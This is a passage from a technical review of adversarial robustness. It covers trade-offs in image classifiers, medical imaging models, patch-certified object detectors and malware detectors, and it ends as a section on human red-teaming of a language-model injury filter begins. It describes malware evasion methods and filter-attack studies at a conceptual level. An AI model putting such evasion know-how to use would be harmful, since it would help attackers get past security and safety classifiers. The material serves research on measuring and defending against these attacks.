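The ordinary network's robust recall was zero in all four classes. A guard that detects cars loses 4 points of clean recall and gains 66 points of robust recall. The cat guard loses 23.5 points and gains 17, so it raises overall recall on cats only if attackers alter more than half of the cat pictures. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with another architecture, with house numbers and with L2 attacks. They report errors by true class, which gives each guard's recall but not its false alarm rate.

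Researchers have published fixes for the gaps between classes every year since 2021, according to the list in *GF-Score* (2026). That paper proposes a way to measure the gaps without running attacks.

### Why hard classes lose most

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes part of the gap between classes to some classes sharing features with others, as cats do with dogs.

Xu and colleagues identified another cause in a model with two normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. The best robust classifier in this model gives the features the same weights as the best ordinary one and differs only in its threshold, which is closer to the more spread-out class.

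The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that normal inputs have scores with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, while harmful inputs have scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classes are equally common, and attackers can shift a score by 1. Each row uses the threshold that gives the fewest errors under a different assumption about attacks.

| Assumption behind the threshold | Threshold | False alarm rate | Clean recall | Robust recall |
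|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −0.34 | 4.8% | 88% | 75% |
| Attacks on both classes | 0.24 | 1.3% | 81% | 65% |
| Attacks on harmful inputs only | −0.58 | 7.8% | 90% | 79% |

Training the guard against attacks on both classes makes it catch fewer harmful inputs, whether or not anyone attacks. At the old threshold, attacked normal inputs are about twice as dense as attacked harmful ones, so raising the threshold slightly prevents about two errors for each one it causes. Accuracy under attack averaged over both classes, which the training aims to maximise, rises from 75% to 77%, but all of the gain is on normal inputs. The theorem on class imbalance by Dobriban and colleagues implies that a rare class loses recall in a similar way.

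An operator who sets the threshold based on the false alarm rate would undo this shift. A shift alone can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, though, because moving a boundary between two classes should raise recall for one of them, and recall fell even for cars and ships.

### Giving more weight to the class that matters

The defence in the third row of the table covers only the attacks that a defender has reason to expect. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) have the designer fill in a cost matrix, which states how harmful it is for an attacker to make an input of one class look like another. For a malware detector, only malware passing as harmless would need a cost above zero. They adapted a training method that yields certificates to minimise robust errors weighted by these costs. On simple networks for digits and CIFAR-10, they report a much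 lower weighted robust error at the same classification accuracy.

The false alarm rate can rise even when accuracy hardly changes. Between the first and third rows of the table, clean accuracy falls only from 91.5% to 91.2%, while the false alarm rate rises from 4.8% to 7.8%. A comparison at equal false alarm rates is therefore needed to tell whether a cost-sensitive method has improved the scoring function or only moved the threshold.

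Reweighting is a cruder way to favour a class. In the example, counting each missed harmful input twice returns the threshold for two-sided attacks to −0.34 and restores the old false alarm rate. With real networks, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that adjusting the weights of the classes during training lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Raising the accuracy of one important class also lowered the overall figure, because accuracy on the other classes fell. To control this more finely, Xu and colleagues split each class's robust error into natural and boundary error, as TRADES does, and limited how far a class's clean error and robust error may exceed the average. Later methods vary the strength of the training attacks by class, or train for the least favourable mixture of classes.

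Newer papers at least report accuracy on the worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports average and worst-class accuracy, both on clean pictures and under several attacks including AutoAttack. It also divides the standard deviation between classes by their average, and treats a smaller value as better. But this value can shrink even when every class gets worse. If the robust recalls of two classes fall from 60% and 40% to 42% and 38%, it drops from 0.2 to 0.05. Worst-class accuracy doesn't have this flaw, but it equals a guard's recall only if the harmful class is the worst one. Neither measure includes false alarms.

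### Medical images

In medicine, clean recall is called sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Some studies combine the two, as Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) did in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* by using balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes. They trained networks with TRADES on five collections of medical images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Under attack, the ordinary networks kept almost no accuracy, while the robust ones kept between 57% and 74%. On clean images, the robust networks scored 2 to 12 points lower than the ordinary ones. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans.

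In a test for one disease, a balanced accuracy of 80% could mean 95% recall with 35% false alarms, or 65% recall with 5% false alarms. The first might suit a screening programme, but the second would miss about a third of patients with the disease. A hospital most needs to know the recall and the false alarm rate, which balanced accuracy doesn't show separately.

A second experiment by Mouton and colleagues suggests why robust networks lose accuracy. They took training pictures that an ordinary network classified correctly, altered each one slightly until the network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a specialist, the resulting pictures would look like ordinary scans with wrong labels. Yet a new network trained on them reached a balanced accuracy of 59% on unaltered tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% for pneumonia on chest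 X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The faint patterns that the attack had changed must therefore carry real diagnostic information. They resemble the weak features in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, and a robust network cannot use much of the information they carry.

Noise, blur, compression and similar faults also break these patterns easily, without any attacker. On retinal scans degraded this way, the ordinary network's balanced accuracy dropped to 27.7%, while the robust network kept 60.9%. The robust networks did better on four of the five collections. Adversarial training might therefore improve recall at a hospital whose scans differ from the training data, although Mouton and colleagues point out that training on degraded pictures could shrink the robust networks' advantage.

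### A claim of no loss on clean scans

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) reported that robustness need not reduce diagnostic performance. Their network has two sets of batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard mean and spread and then apply a learned scale and offset. During training, clean scans pass through one set and attacked scans through the other, but both kinds of scan share all the network's other parameters.

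Han and colleagues found no significant difference between this network and an ordinary one on lung CT, knee MRI and chest X-rays. They also published sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis, so readers can check the claim. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary network first, then the result for the one with two sets of layers. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it.

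| Finding | Clean recall | False alarm rate | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lung tumour (CT) | 84.6% → 89.3% | 6.7% → 12.2% | 0.952 → 0.955 |
| Partial knee ligament tear (MRI) | 66.0% → 62.6% | 26.5% → 26.9% | 0.742 → 0.741 |
| Fluid around the lung (X-ray) | 78.1% → 79.7% | 13.0% → 10.9% | 0.912 → 0.931 |
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 100% → 100% | 27.3% → 41.2% | 0.857 → 0.794 |
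| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | 71.4% → 56.9% | 20.5% → 0.5% | 0.865 → 0.791 |

The results are mixed. For fluid around the lung, the new network is better on every measure. For pneumonia, it catches the same patients but raises 50% more false alarms. The networks are harder to compare on collapsed lungs, because Han and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each and the false alarm rates ended up far apart. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is lower for the new network.

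"No significant difference" is weak evidence here. The X-ray test set had only 202 scans, and the figures for collapsed lungs are consistent with just seven cases, of which the ordinary network caught five and the new one four. Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p < 0.001. Even if the new network had missed all five cases that the ordinary one caught, a simple test that swaps the two networks' answers at random would give a p of about 0.03, too high to count as significant. They also tested the networks on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. There the new network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on three conditions, including two on which it had been ahead in the small test. As possible reasons, they suggest that the X-rays differed in brightness and that robust learning needs more data. A lack of examples may also explain the result for pneumonia,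 since only 2.4% of the training collection showed it.

Han and colleagues trained against a mild attack, ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005. That is about 1.3 levels on a 256-level brightness scale and less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Withstanding such small changes is still useful. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which changes of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

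A more serious problem is that the clean accuracy and the robustness come from different sets of layers. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested each set separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the clean set, the network had 94.9% clean accuracy and 0.1% under AutoAttack. With the other set, it had 82.8% and 46.2%. Users have to pick one set for each picture, and *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) notes that they don't know at that point whether the picture is an attack. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) makes the same criticism and uses a second set only during training.

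The CIFAR-10 experiments also show that a ten-step PGD test can greatly overstate robustness. A network with a single set of layers, trained on both clean and attacked pictures, kept 49.8% accuracy against ten steps of PGD but only 7.0% against AutoAttack. Han and colleagues may have two networks that share most of their parameters, one accurate and the other resistant to small changes. Running both and raising an alarm when either does would catch every attack that at least one of them detects, but it would also include the false alarms of both.

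The trade-off was smaller on microscope slides of kidney cancer. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), ordinary adversarial training lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.960 to 0.954 on clean slides, and the area stayed at 0.932 under the strongest PGD attack. The version with two sets of layers scored 0.946 on clean slides and gave no better protection. On a second, harder task, adversarial training lowered the area from 0.782 to 0.754. The training budget was 0.0015, less than half a brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve averages over all false alarm rates, so the loss at the rate a laboratory would use could be larger or smaller.

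### Two detectors against a printed patch

An object detector draws boxes around people, cars and other objects in a picture. An attacker can hide an object from it with a printed patch, for instance on a T-shirt. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch at will, so the attack size is the area of the patch. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certified defence against such hiding attacks. It runs two detectors and raises an alarm when one finds an object that the other has missed.

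The defence has two parts. The first is an ordinary detector, which is accurate but easy to fool. The second estimates only where there are objects in the picture, and its design limits the effect of a patch. It divides the picture into a grid of cells and judges each cell from a square of 33 by 33 pixels. In a picture of 416 by 416 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 cells in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 cells. The defence also sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can erase the evidence for an object in the cells it reaches but can't cancel the evidence from other cells.

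The two detectors can then agree or disagree:

- If both find an object, the system reports the ordinary detector's box.
- If only the ordinary detector finds one, the system trusts it, because the second detector misses many objects.
- If the second detector finds a dense cluster of cells that no box covers, the system raises an alarm.

To certify an object, a program tries every position the patch could take. For each, it removes all the evidence the patch could affect and checks whether enough remains to raise an alarm. If enough remains at every position, no patch of that size can hide the object without raising the alarm, whatever the patch's pattern. Certified recall is the share of objects that pass this check and that the ordinary detector finds in the clean picture. It is a lower bound on robust recall when an alarm counts as a detection.

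Xiang and Mittal report all three quantities. The results below are for the ordinary detector YOLOv4 and a patch that covers 0.6% of the image. The detector's confidence threshold determines the clean recall.

| Pictures | Clean recall | False alarm rate per picture | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20 kinds of object) | 80% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
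| MS COCO (80 kinds of object) | 60% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 80% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

Xiang and Mittal call the loss in clean performance negligible, and by the usual measure it is. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, fell by less than one point. The false alarm rate of 1.7% seems more serious on the road. At ten pictures a second, it comes to about ten false alarms a minute, though they would probably come in bursts because neighbouring pictures are alike. Xiang and Mittal suggest that an alarm could hand control back to the driver, but drivers would not tolerate such frequent interruptions for long.

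A patch's position affects certified recall much more than its size does. In a test on PASCAL VOC with a simulated ordinary detector that makes no errors on clean pictures, certified recall was 28.6% for a distant patch, 20.7% for a close one and 8.3% for one on the object. Shrinking the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the area, raised recall by only 2.0 points for a close patch and 2.8 points for one on the object. Two patches on the object reduced certified recall more than one did, even when their combined area was smaller. In a trial on 50 pictures, certified recall was 8.7% with one patch of 32 by 32 pixels and 5.0% with two of 16 by 16.

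On KITTI, 45% of objects are smaller than the patch, which can completely cover a distant pedestrian and hide her from a human driver too. Certified recall is higher for large objects, at about 60% for dogs when the patch is close by. A nearby car is more dangerous than a distant one, so the average recall may understate how useful the certificates are. The certificates also cover every possible patch position, while a real attacker may have only a few to choose from.

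Lowering the score at which the second detector counts a cell as part of an object raises certified recall but causes more false alarms. Xiang and Mittal chose a setting that kept false alarms on PASCAL VOC below 1% with the error-free detector. Larger viewing windows reduce false alarms, but a patch then affects more of them, which lowers certified recall.

Adversarial training lowers a detector's performance on clean pictures far more than DetectorGuard does. Xiang and Mittal cite a 2019 detector whose average precision fell by about 26 points on PASCAL VOC and by more than 10 on MS COCO after adversarial training. Its designers wanted it to resist faint changes to the whole picture, so its robustness isn't comparable with certificates against patches. Clean performance differs because the adversarially trained detector has to find every object itself, whereas DetectorGuard uses an ordinary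 detector to find objects and a robust one only to raise alarms. The robust detector's weaknesses therefore lead to false alarms and objects without a certificate, but hardly affect average precision on clean pictures.

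## Experiments on malware detectors

Researchers who test malware detectors often report recall, false alarms and attack size together, because a detector that raises too many false alarms is useless however well it resists attacks. On a computer with 5,000 harmless program files, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would block 50 of them, so testers typically set the detection threshold to give a rate between 0.5% and 2%. The attacker's main constraint is that the altered program must still work.

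Researchers attack these detectors in two ways. A feature-space attack changes the numbers that the detector computes from a file, without having to produce a file that matches them. A file-level attack changes the program itself while keeping it working. Feature-space attacks are easier to optimise, but the numbers they produce may describe a program that nobody can write, such as ransomware that never calls an encryption function.

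### One detector and two kinds of attack

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested both kinds of attack on a detector called AdvDA, which turns a Windows file into a picture and classifies it with ResNet-18, an image network. Malware changes quickly. In their collection, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. AdvDA therefore retrains every month on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones, and learns features that look alike in both. The older malware dated from March to May 2024. For each of the five test months, August to December, the 500 new files came from the month before.

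Li and colleagues set each model's threshold separately to give false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the same harmless files. There were only about 2,000 of these files, so the threshold for 0.5% depends on about ten of them. The harmless files had no dates, so they had to assume that harmless software does not change over time.

The feature-space attack was PGD, which had full access to the model and could change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255. The file-level attack was MalGuise, which rearranges a program's control flow without changing its behaviour. It had access only to the detector's score and could lengthen the file by at most 5%.

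Li and colleagues compared the undefended detector with eight hardened versions. They trained six on PGD attacks and two on files that MalGuise had altered. For some versions they used attacks only on the new files, and for others on the old files as well. The table shows results for six of the nine models, averaged over the test months and the three false alarm rates.

| Attacks used in training | Clean recall | Attack success, PGD at 8/255 | Attack success, file-level | Training time (hours) |
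|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, new files | 68.4% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 0.71 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new files | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 0.90 |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new files | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 0.90 |
| File-level, new files | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 0.76 |
| File-level, old and new files | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 18.40 |

Training a detector to resist larger changes lowers its recall more. At equal false alarm rates, training on changes of 2/255 lowered clean recall by at most 8 points, and training on changes of 8/255 lowered it by 10 to 16. PGD at 2/255 succeeded every time against the undefended detector, but only 3.2% of the time against the version trained on such attacks on old and new files. When the attack size rose to 8/255, that version failed three times out of four.

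Attacks also succeeded less often at higher false alarm rates. Against the version trained on 2/255 attacks on new files only, PGD at 2/255 succeeded 40% of the time at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. Allowing more false alarms lowers the detection threshold, so the attacker has to reduce a malicious file's score further to evade detection, as in the example with normally distributed scores.

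Whether the defence justifies losing 10 to 16 points of recall depends on whether anyone can carry out the attack. PGD sets pixel values without checking that a working program could produce them. If attackers could build such programs, and if the success rates in the table held for all the malware that each model catches, the version trained at 8/255 would catch about 51% of attacked files and the undefended detector would catch none. The operator would then gain from the defence once attackers disguised more than about a fifth of their files. If no such programs exist, the defence only lowers recall.

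The file-level attack does produce working programs. Training on altered versions of the new files cut its success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% and lowered clean recall by at most 4 points. Altering the old files as well cut the success rate to 3.2%, but lowered clean recall by 32 to 44 points and took 77 times as long as training the undefended detector, with nearly all of that time spent generating the altered files. Li and colleagues think recall fell because the alterations are specific to each file, so the model learned from examples that resembled neither ordinary old malware nor new malware. The altered files replaced the originals in training, and keeping both might avoid some of the loss in recall.

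This last version is the most robust of the nine by attack success rate. But it catches only 31% of malware without an attack, so it can't catch more than that under one. If the 12.9% held for all the malware that the undefended detector catches, that detector would still catch about 61% under the file-level attack, and the low-overhead defence about 66%.

Neither family of defences protected reliably against the other's attack. PGD succeeded every time against both file-level defences. The file-level attack succeeded between 10% and 15% of the time against the six versions trained on PGD, compared with 13% against the undefended detector, and results varied by more than that difference from month to month. PGD makes small changes all over the picture, whereas a file-level attack makes larger changes in a few places. Defences for image classifiers also transferred inconsistently between attack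 types. Li and colleagues suggest running one detector of each kind and flagging a file if either detector flags it. Each detector would then need a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate down.

The file-level attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older network that reads a file's raw bytes. The paper attributes AdvDA's resistance to its image network, which responds mainly to large-scale patterns, and to its training on features that old and new files share. Some of the difference may come from the choice of test files, which favoured AdvDA and the models built from it.

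### The common malware set

Li and colleagues attacked only the "common malware set", the files that all nine models detect at a given false alarm rate. This avoids an averaging error that arises when each model is tested on a different set of files and a model with low recall is tested on an easier set.

The common sets are small, with 54 to 541 files out of 1,210 to 1,613 malware files a month, depending on the month and the false alarm rate. Over the five months, they make up 9% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 20% at 1% and 31% at 2%. In the smallest set, one successful attack adds almost two percentage points to the success rate.

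The common sets also favour the files that are easiest to detect. Suppose a detector catches 70 of 100 malware files, and an attack then successfully disguises the 14 that were detected with the least confidence, a success rate of 20%. If a second detector in the comparison catches only the 30 most obvious files, the common set shrinks to those 30. The attack cannot disguise any of them, so its success rate against the first detector drops to zero, although that detector has not changed. In the experiment, the version with 31% recall shrinks the common set in the same way, so the 13% success rate against the undefended detector may be much too low for malware in general.

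In *REPLICANT*, a study of Android malware, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) also attacked only malware that all their target detectors catch, and their results suggest how much this selection can matter. When they counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it, their attack succeeded 78.8% of the time. They then required four products, which left malware that was more blatant. The detectors' miss rate on malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, so more of the malware qualified for the attack, and the success rate rose to 94.1%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the larger test set and partly to improvements in the substitute detectors on which the attacker practised, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

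Robust recall needs no common set, because it already counts the files that a model misses without an attack.

### Counting the features an attacker changes

Many Android detectors describe an app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks to read text messages. The natural measure of attack size is the number of features the attacker must change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured this for eight detectors with 10,000 features each. Their attack uses full knowledge of the detector to search for the fewest changes that get a malicious app past it.

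| Detector | False alarm rate | Clean recall | Median features changed | Attack success with up to 10 changes | Attack success without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.1% | 97.9% | 4 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, one kind of attack | 6.5% | 98.9% | 10 | 51.4% | 99.5% |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 9.6% | 99.2% | 30 | 23.3% | 96.6% |
| Added detector for altered apps (ICNN) | 10.6% | 98.0% | 4 | 94.8% | 100% |
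| Both adversarial training and an added detector (PAD-SMA) | 10.4% | 99.2% | 13 | 36.3% | 94.6% |

Training on mixed attacks raised the median attack size from 4 features to 30 and cut the share of missed malware from 2.1% to 0.8%, but it also tripled the false alarm rate. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi didn't hold that rate fixed, so some of the improvement may come from a lower effective threshold.

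AT-MaxMA's gain in clean recall probably comes from raising more false alarms. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the undefended detector would miss only about 0.5% of malware at a false alarm rate of 9.6%, slightly less than AT-MaxMA misses. The increase in the number of changes an attacker needs is harder to explain this way, because ICNN raises even more false alarms and an attacker still needs only four changes to evade it. The comparison isn't exact, since ICNN flags extra apps with a second model instead of lowering the first model's threshold, but it suggests that adversarial training improved the scoring function against these attacks.

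The medians cover only successful attacks, but this matters little here because almost every attack eventually succeeds and the detectors miss few malicious apps before they are attacked. The limit on the number of changes matters more. With up to 50 changes, attacks succeed 65% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 90% against PAD-SMA, but without a limit PAD-SMA does slightly better than AT-MaxMA.

PAD-SMA's second model is trained to recognise altered apps. When the attacker ignored that model, 3.3% of attacks got past the whole system, but an adaptive attack that took the second model into account succeeded 94.6% of the time.

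Some of these systems can also set suspicious apps aside instead of labelling them. When DNN+ does this, its false alarm rate is 2.2% and its clean recall is 98.5%, both better than the undefended detector's. But these figures exclude the 5% of apps it leaves undecided. If it flags them all, its false alarm rate rises to 6.2%.

All of these are feature-space attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi rely on an approximate method for turning changed features back into changed apps. A real attacker may need more changes than the table shows, because deleting a feature can break the malware.

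### Detectors whose scores added content cannot lower

A malware author can easily add content to a program but often can't remove anything without breaking it, especially when using malware bought from someone else. A monotone detector exploits this difference, because adding content never lowers the program's score.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the guarantee precisely. Let M be the set of changes that the attacker can make, and let φ(P) be the list of features that the detector extracts from program P. The guarantee needs two conditions. First, no change in M may lower any feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever the attacker can turn P into P′. Second, the score s must never fall when a feature rises. Together they give

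s(φ(P′)) ≥ s(φ(P))

If a malicious file scores above the detector's threshold, so does every disguised version of it. Unlike most certificates, this guarantee holds however many changes the attacker makes. The attack size is therefore infinite for every malicious file that the detector catches and zero for every one that it misses. This makes the robust recall curve a flat line at the level of clean recall, so the defence's only drawbacks are lower clean recall and more false alarms.

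A monotone detector loses accuracy because it can't treat anything an attacker can add as evidence that a program is harmless. An ordinary detector might give a program a lower score for containing help texts and printing functions, since malware rarely has them. An attacker can copy both into the malware, so a monotone detector has to ignore them or count them as suspicious.

The guarantee does not cover changes that lower a feature's value. An attacker with the source code may be able to make such changes by removing functions or replacing them with equivalents. The guarantee also fails if the features are badly chosen. For example, many detectors measure what proportion of a file each byte value makes up, and an attacker can lower that proportion by adding other bytes. Malware that the detector misses in its original form still gets through.

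Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, by running eight attacks on 200 detected malware files, with one minute allowed per attack. The trees in the table are gradient-boosted decision trees, a common classifier that adds up the results of many small decision rules.

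| Features | Detector | Area under ROC curve | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Ordinary trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotone trees | 76.2% | 100% |

A monotone detector with EMBER features is no harder to fool than an ordinary one, because attackers can lower many of the features. With the 40 chosen features, the guarantee holds, but the area under the curve drops from 92.3% to 76.2%. In this test, the guarantee prevented only the last 1% of evasions. However, one-minute attacks are a mild test, and the guarantee also covers stronger attacks that use the same kinds of change.

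The area under the curve understates how much detection would be lost in use. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, areas of 97.5%, 92.3% and 76.2% would correspond to recalls of about 67%, 38% and 9% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Real score distributions differ, so these recalls are rough guides, but a detector that caught a tenth of malware would be little use even if nobody could evade it. According to Gimenez and colleagues, the monotone detectors that Íñigo Íncer Romeo and colleagues proposed in 2018 also lost a lot of detection performance.

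In theory, better features could remove the loss. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably processed features. However, they construct those features by ordering programs by the detector's own score, so the proof requires a good robust detector to begin with and gives no method for finding one.

Their system ERDALT tries to learn the processing from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one. The first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so the first count isn't monotone, but the sum of the two doesn't change. ERDALT looks for weighted sums that known attacks can't lower and uses them as inputs to a monotone network. If the training examples covered every change an attacker could make to the features, the detector would be provably robust. In practice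 they don't, and Gimenez and colleagues claim only empirical robustness.

ERDALT reached an area of 93.0%, and 96.0% of files resisted every attack. When combined with adversarial training, it resisted every attack, but its area dropped to 85.5%. Adversarial training of ordinary trees gave an area of 97.6% and resisted about 95% of attacks, so it detected more than ERDALT alone and was almost as robust. Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature that the known attacks could lower, then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, without any monotone constraint. Its area was 95.2%, and no attack succeeded. The test used only 200 files, so the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as 1.5%, and other attacks might do better.

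### Detectors with several stages

Commercial antivirus products usually run several checks, starting with those that need the least computation. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a three-stage system to study how this affects robustness. The first stage compares a file with patterns from known malware and a list of known harmless programs. The second scores the file without running it. The third runs the file in an emulator and classifies its behaviour.

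In the standard version, a file that isn't on the harmless list has to pass all the stages before the system accepts it. Harmless files therefore go through the slow emulator, and the average check takes at least four seconds. Faster versions let the second stage accept a file if its estimated probability of being malware is at most δ, and reject it if the probability is at least 1 − δ. Only the uncertain files go to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions at a false alarm rate of about 1%, with δ between 0.01% and 3.7%.

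On clean files, the shortcut barely worsens detection. The version that was fastest to train used the largest δ and trained the third stage on 3,373 files instead of more than 67,000. It still caught about 96% of clean malware. Among the versions with a shortcut, recall rose with δ, because the emulator stage is less accurate than the second stage and classified fewer files as δ grew.

Under attack, the standard version did best almost throughout, and the versions with the smallest training sets did worst. The shortcut makes evasion easier because, with δ at 3.7%, an attacker only has to disguise a file well enough to bring the second stage's estimate below 3.7% for it to skip the emulator. The third stage of the fastest version stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it, because it had learned from so few files. Of the faster versions, the one with a δ of about 0.3% did best. A recall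 of 96% at 1% false alarms therefore doesn't show whether the system has become easier to evade.

In the standard version, the first stage's simple pattern matching stopped about 75% of attacks if the attacker didn't know the patterns, and about 25% if the attacker knew and avoided them. The extra protection from secrecy disappears once someone extracts the patterns, which antivirus products often store on the user's own computer.

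Ponte and colleagues limited one group of attacks by how much they lengthened the file, to 0.5, 1 or 1.5 kilobytes. Other attacks inserted whole sections copied from harmless programs. In the main results, a file counts as missed if any of the attacks available to a given attacker succeeds, so these results don't show how recall falls as the file grows. The attacks were made against the early stages or a substitute, then tried on the complete system. An attacker who could test each change on the complete system might succeed more often. Even failed attacks slow the system down, because disguised files are longer and more of them need the emulator.

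### Training against attackers that learn

A defender can train a detector on one round of attacks, or keep attacking and retraining it. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches, using the number of queries as a measure of attack size. Their automated attacker tries changes that preserve a program's behaviour and learns which ones work. In each round of the repeated version, it attacks the current detector, and the defender then retrains on the original files and all the modified files that have evaded detection so far.

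Ordinary detectors and those retrained once let through up to 90% of attacked files. After repeated rounds of retraining, detectors let through between 0 and 1.89%, and a successful evasion took on average up to about a hundred times as many queries, though this average comes from few successes. Jurečková and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three malware families, which is easier than detecting malware in general, and tested each detector with the same attack program they had used for training.

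McFadden and colleagues tested whether such robustness holds against a different attacker. Their attack on Android detectors learns a general strategy for adding code from harmless apps and deciding when to query the detector. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts got 78.8% of malware past it within 20 queries, averaging 7.4 queries per file. For training, they gave the attacker full access to the detector. They compared their attack with an older one that picks whichever change looks best at each step. The table gives averages over seven detectors. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

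| Attack used in training | F1 in the first month | F1 over three years | Success of learned attack | Success of older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Older attack | 77.3% | 27.8% | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Learned attack | 74.8% | 29.5% | 9.9% | 16.3% |

Detectors trained against the learned attack were more robust, even against the older attack, which they had not trained on. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the learned attack, which tries many combinations of changes during its training, while the older attack keeps reusing a small group of changes.

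Adversarial training lowered F1 at first, but the hardened detectors held up slightly better as malware changed over the following three years, possibly because the disguised apps used in training roughly resembled later malware. Four of the seven detectors improved over the three years. With the learned attack, the random forest lost 1.5 points in the first month but gained 8.3 over three years, while the support vector machine, a simple linear detector, lost over both periods.

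F1 depends on both recall and false alarms, so a shift in the threshold could also produce this pattern. A detector that flags more apps loses precision at first, but later catches more of the malware that has come to look more normal. All the three-year scores are low. For comparison, flagging every app would give an F1 of 18%, because about a tenth of the apps are malware.

The robustness also depended on the attacker's methods staying the same. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with half of the available changes held back. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when it could use only the changes from training, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the available changes.

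To keep hardened detectors up to date, McFadden and colleagues retrained them on selected new apps with fresh labels. Performance on clean apps recovered, but robustness to adversarial examples declined. Adding adversarial training to the updates preserved both.

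## Human attackers and live traffic: evidence from text filters

Testers can measure the size of an attack on a program by counting the bytes the attacker adds or the features that change, but text has no comparable unit. Counting changed words doesn't work, because one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing every word. Researchers who test text filters therefore often pay people to attack them, and measure attack size by how many hours or attempts a success takes.

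If attackers succeed at a steady rate, the best estimate of the mean time per success is the total time T divided by the number of successes n. The relative error of this estimate is about 1/√n, which is 10% after 100 successes and 50% after four. If nobody succeeds in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T per hour, because attackers with that rate would fail throughout with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. A thousand hours without a success therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only mean times shorter than about 330 hours.

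The effort people need to get past a filter also depends on their skill and tools, and it measures only how hard the first success is. Someone who has found a way past the filter can often reuse or publish it.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experiment of this kind. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one language model to continue stories by a sentence and a second, with 304 million parameters, to reject any sentence in which someone gets hurt. An injury counted if it left at least a bruise or a cut.

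Ziegler and colleagues hardened the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote sentences that fooled it, then a language model paraphrased these, and finally the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, they trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. They removed one ordinary example for every adversarial example they added, so each of the four classifiers learned from 166,210 examples.

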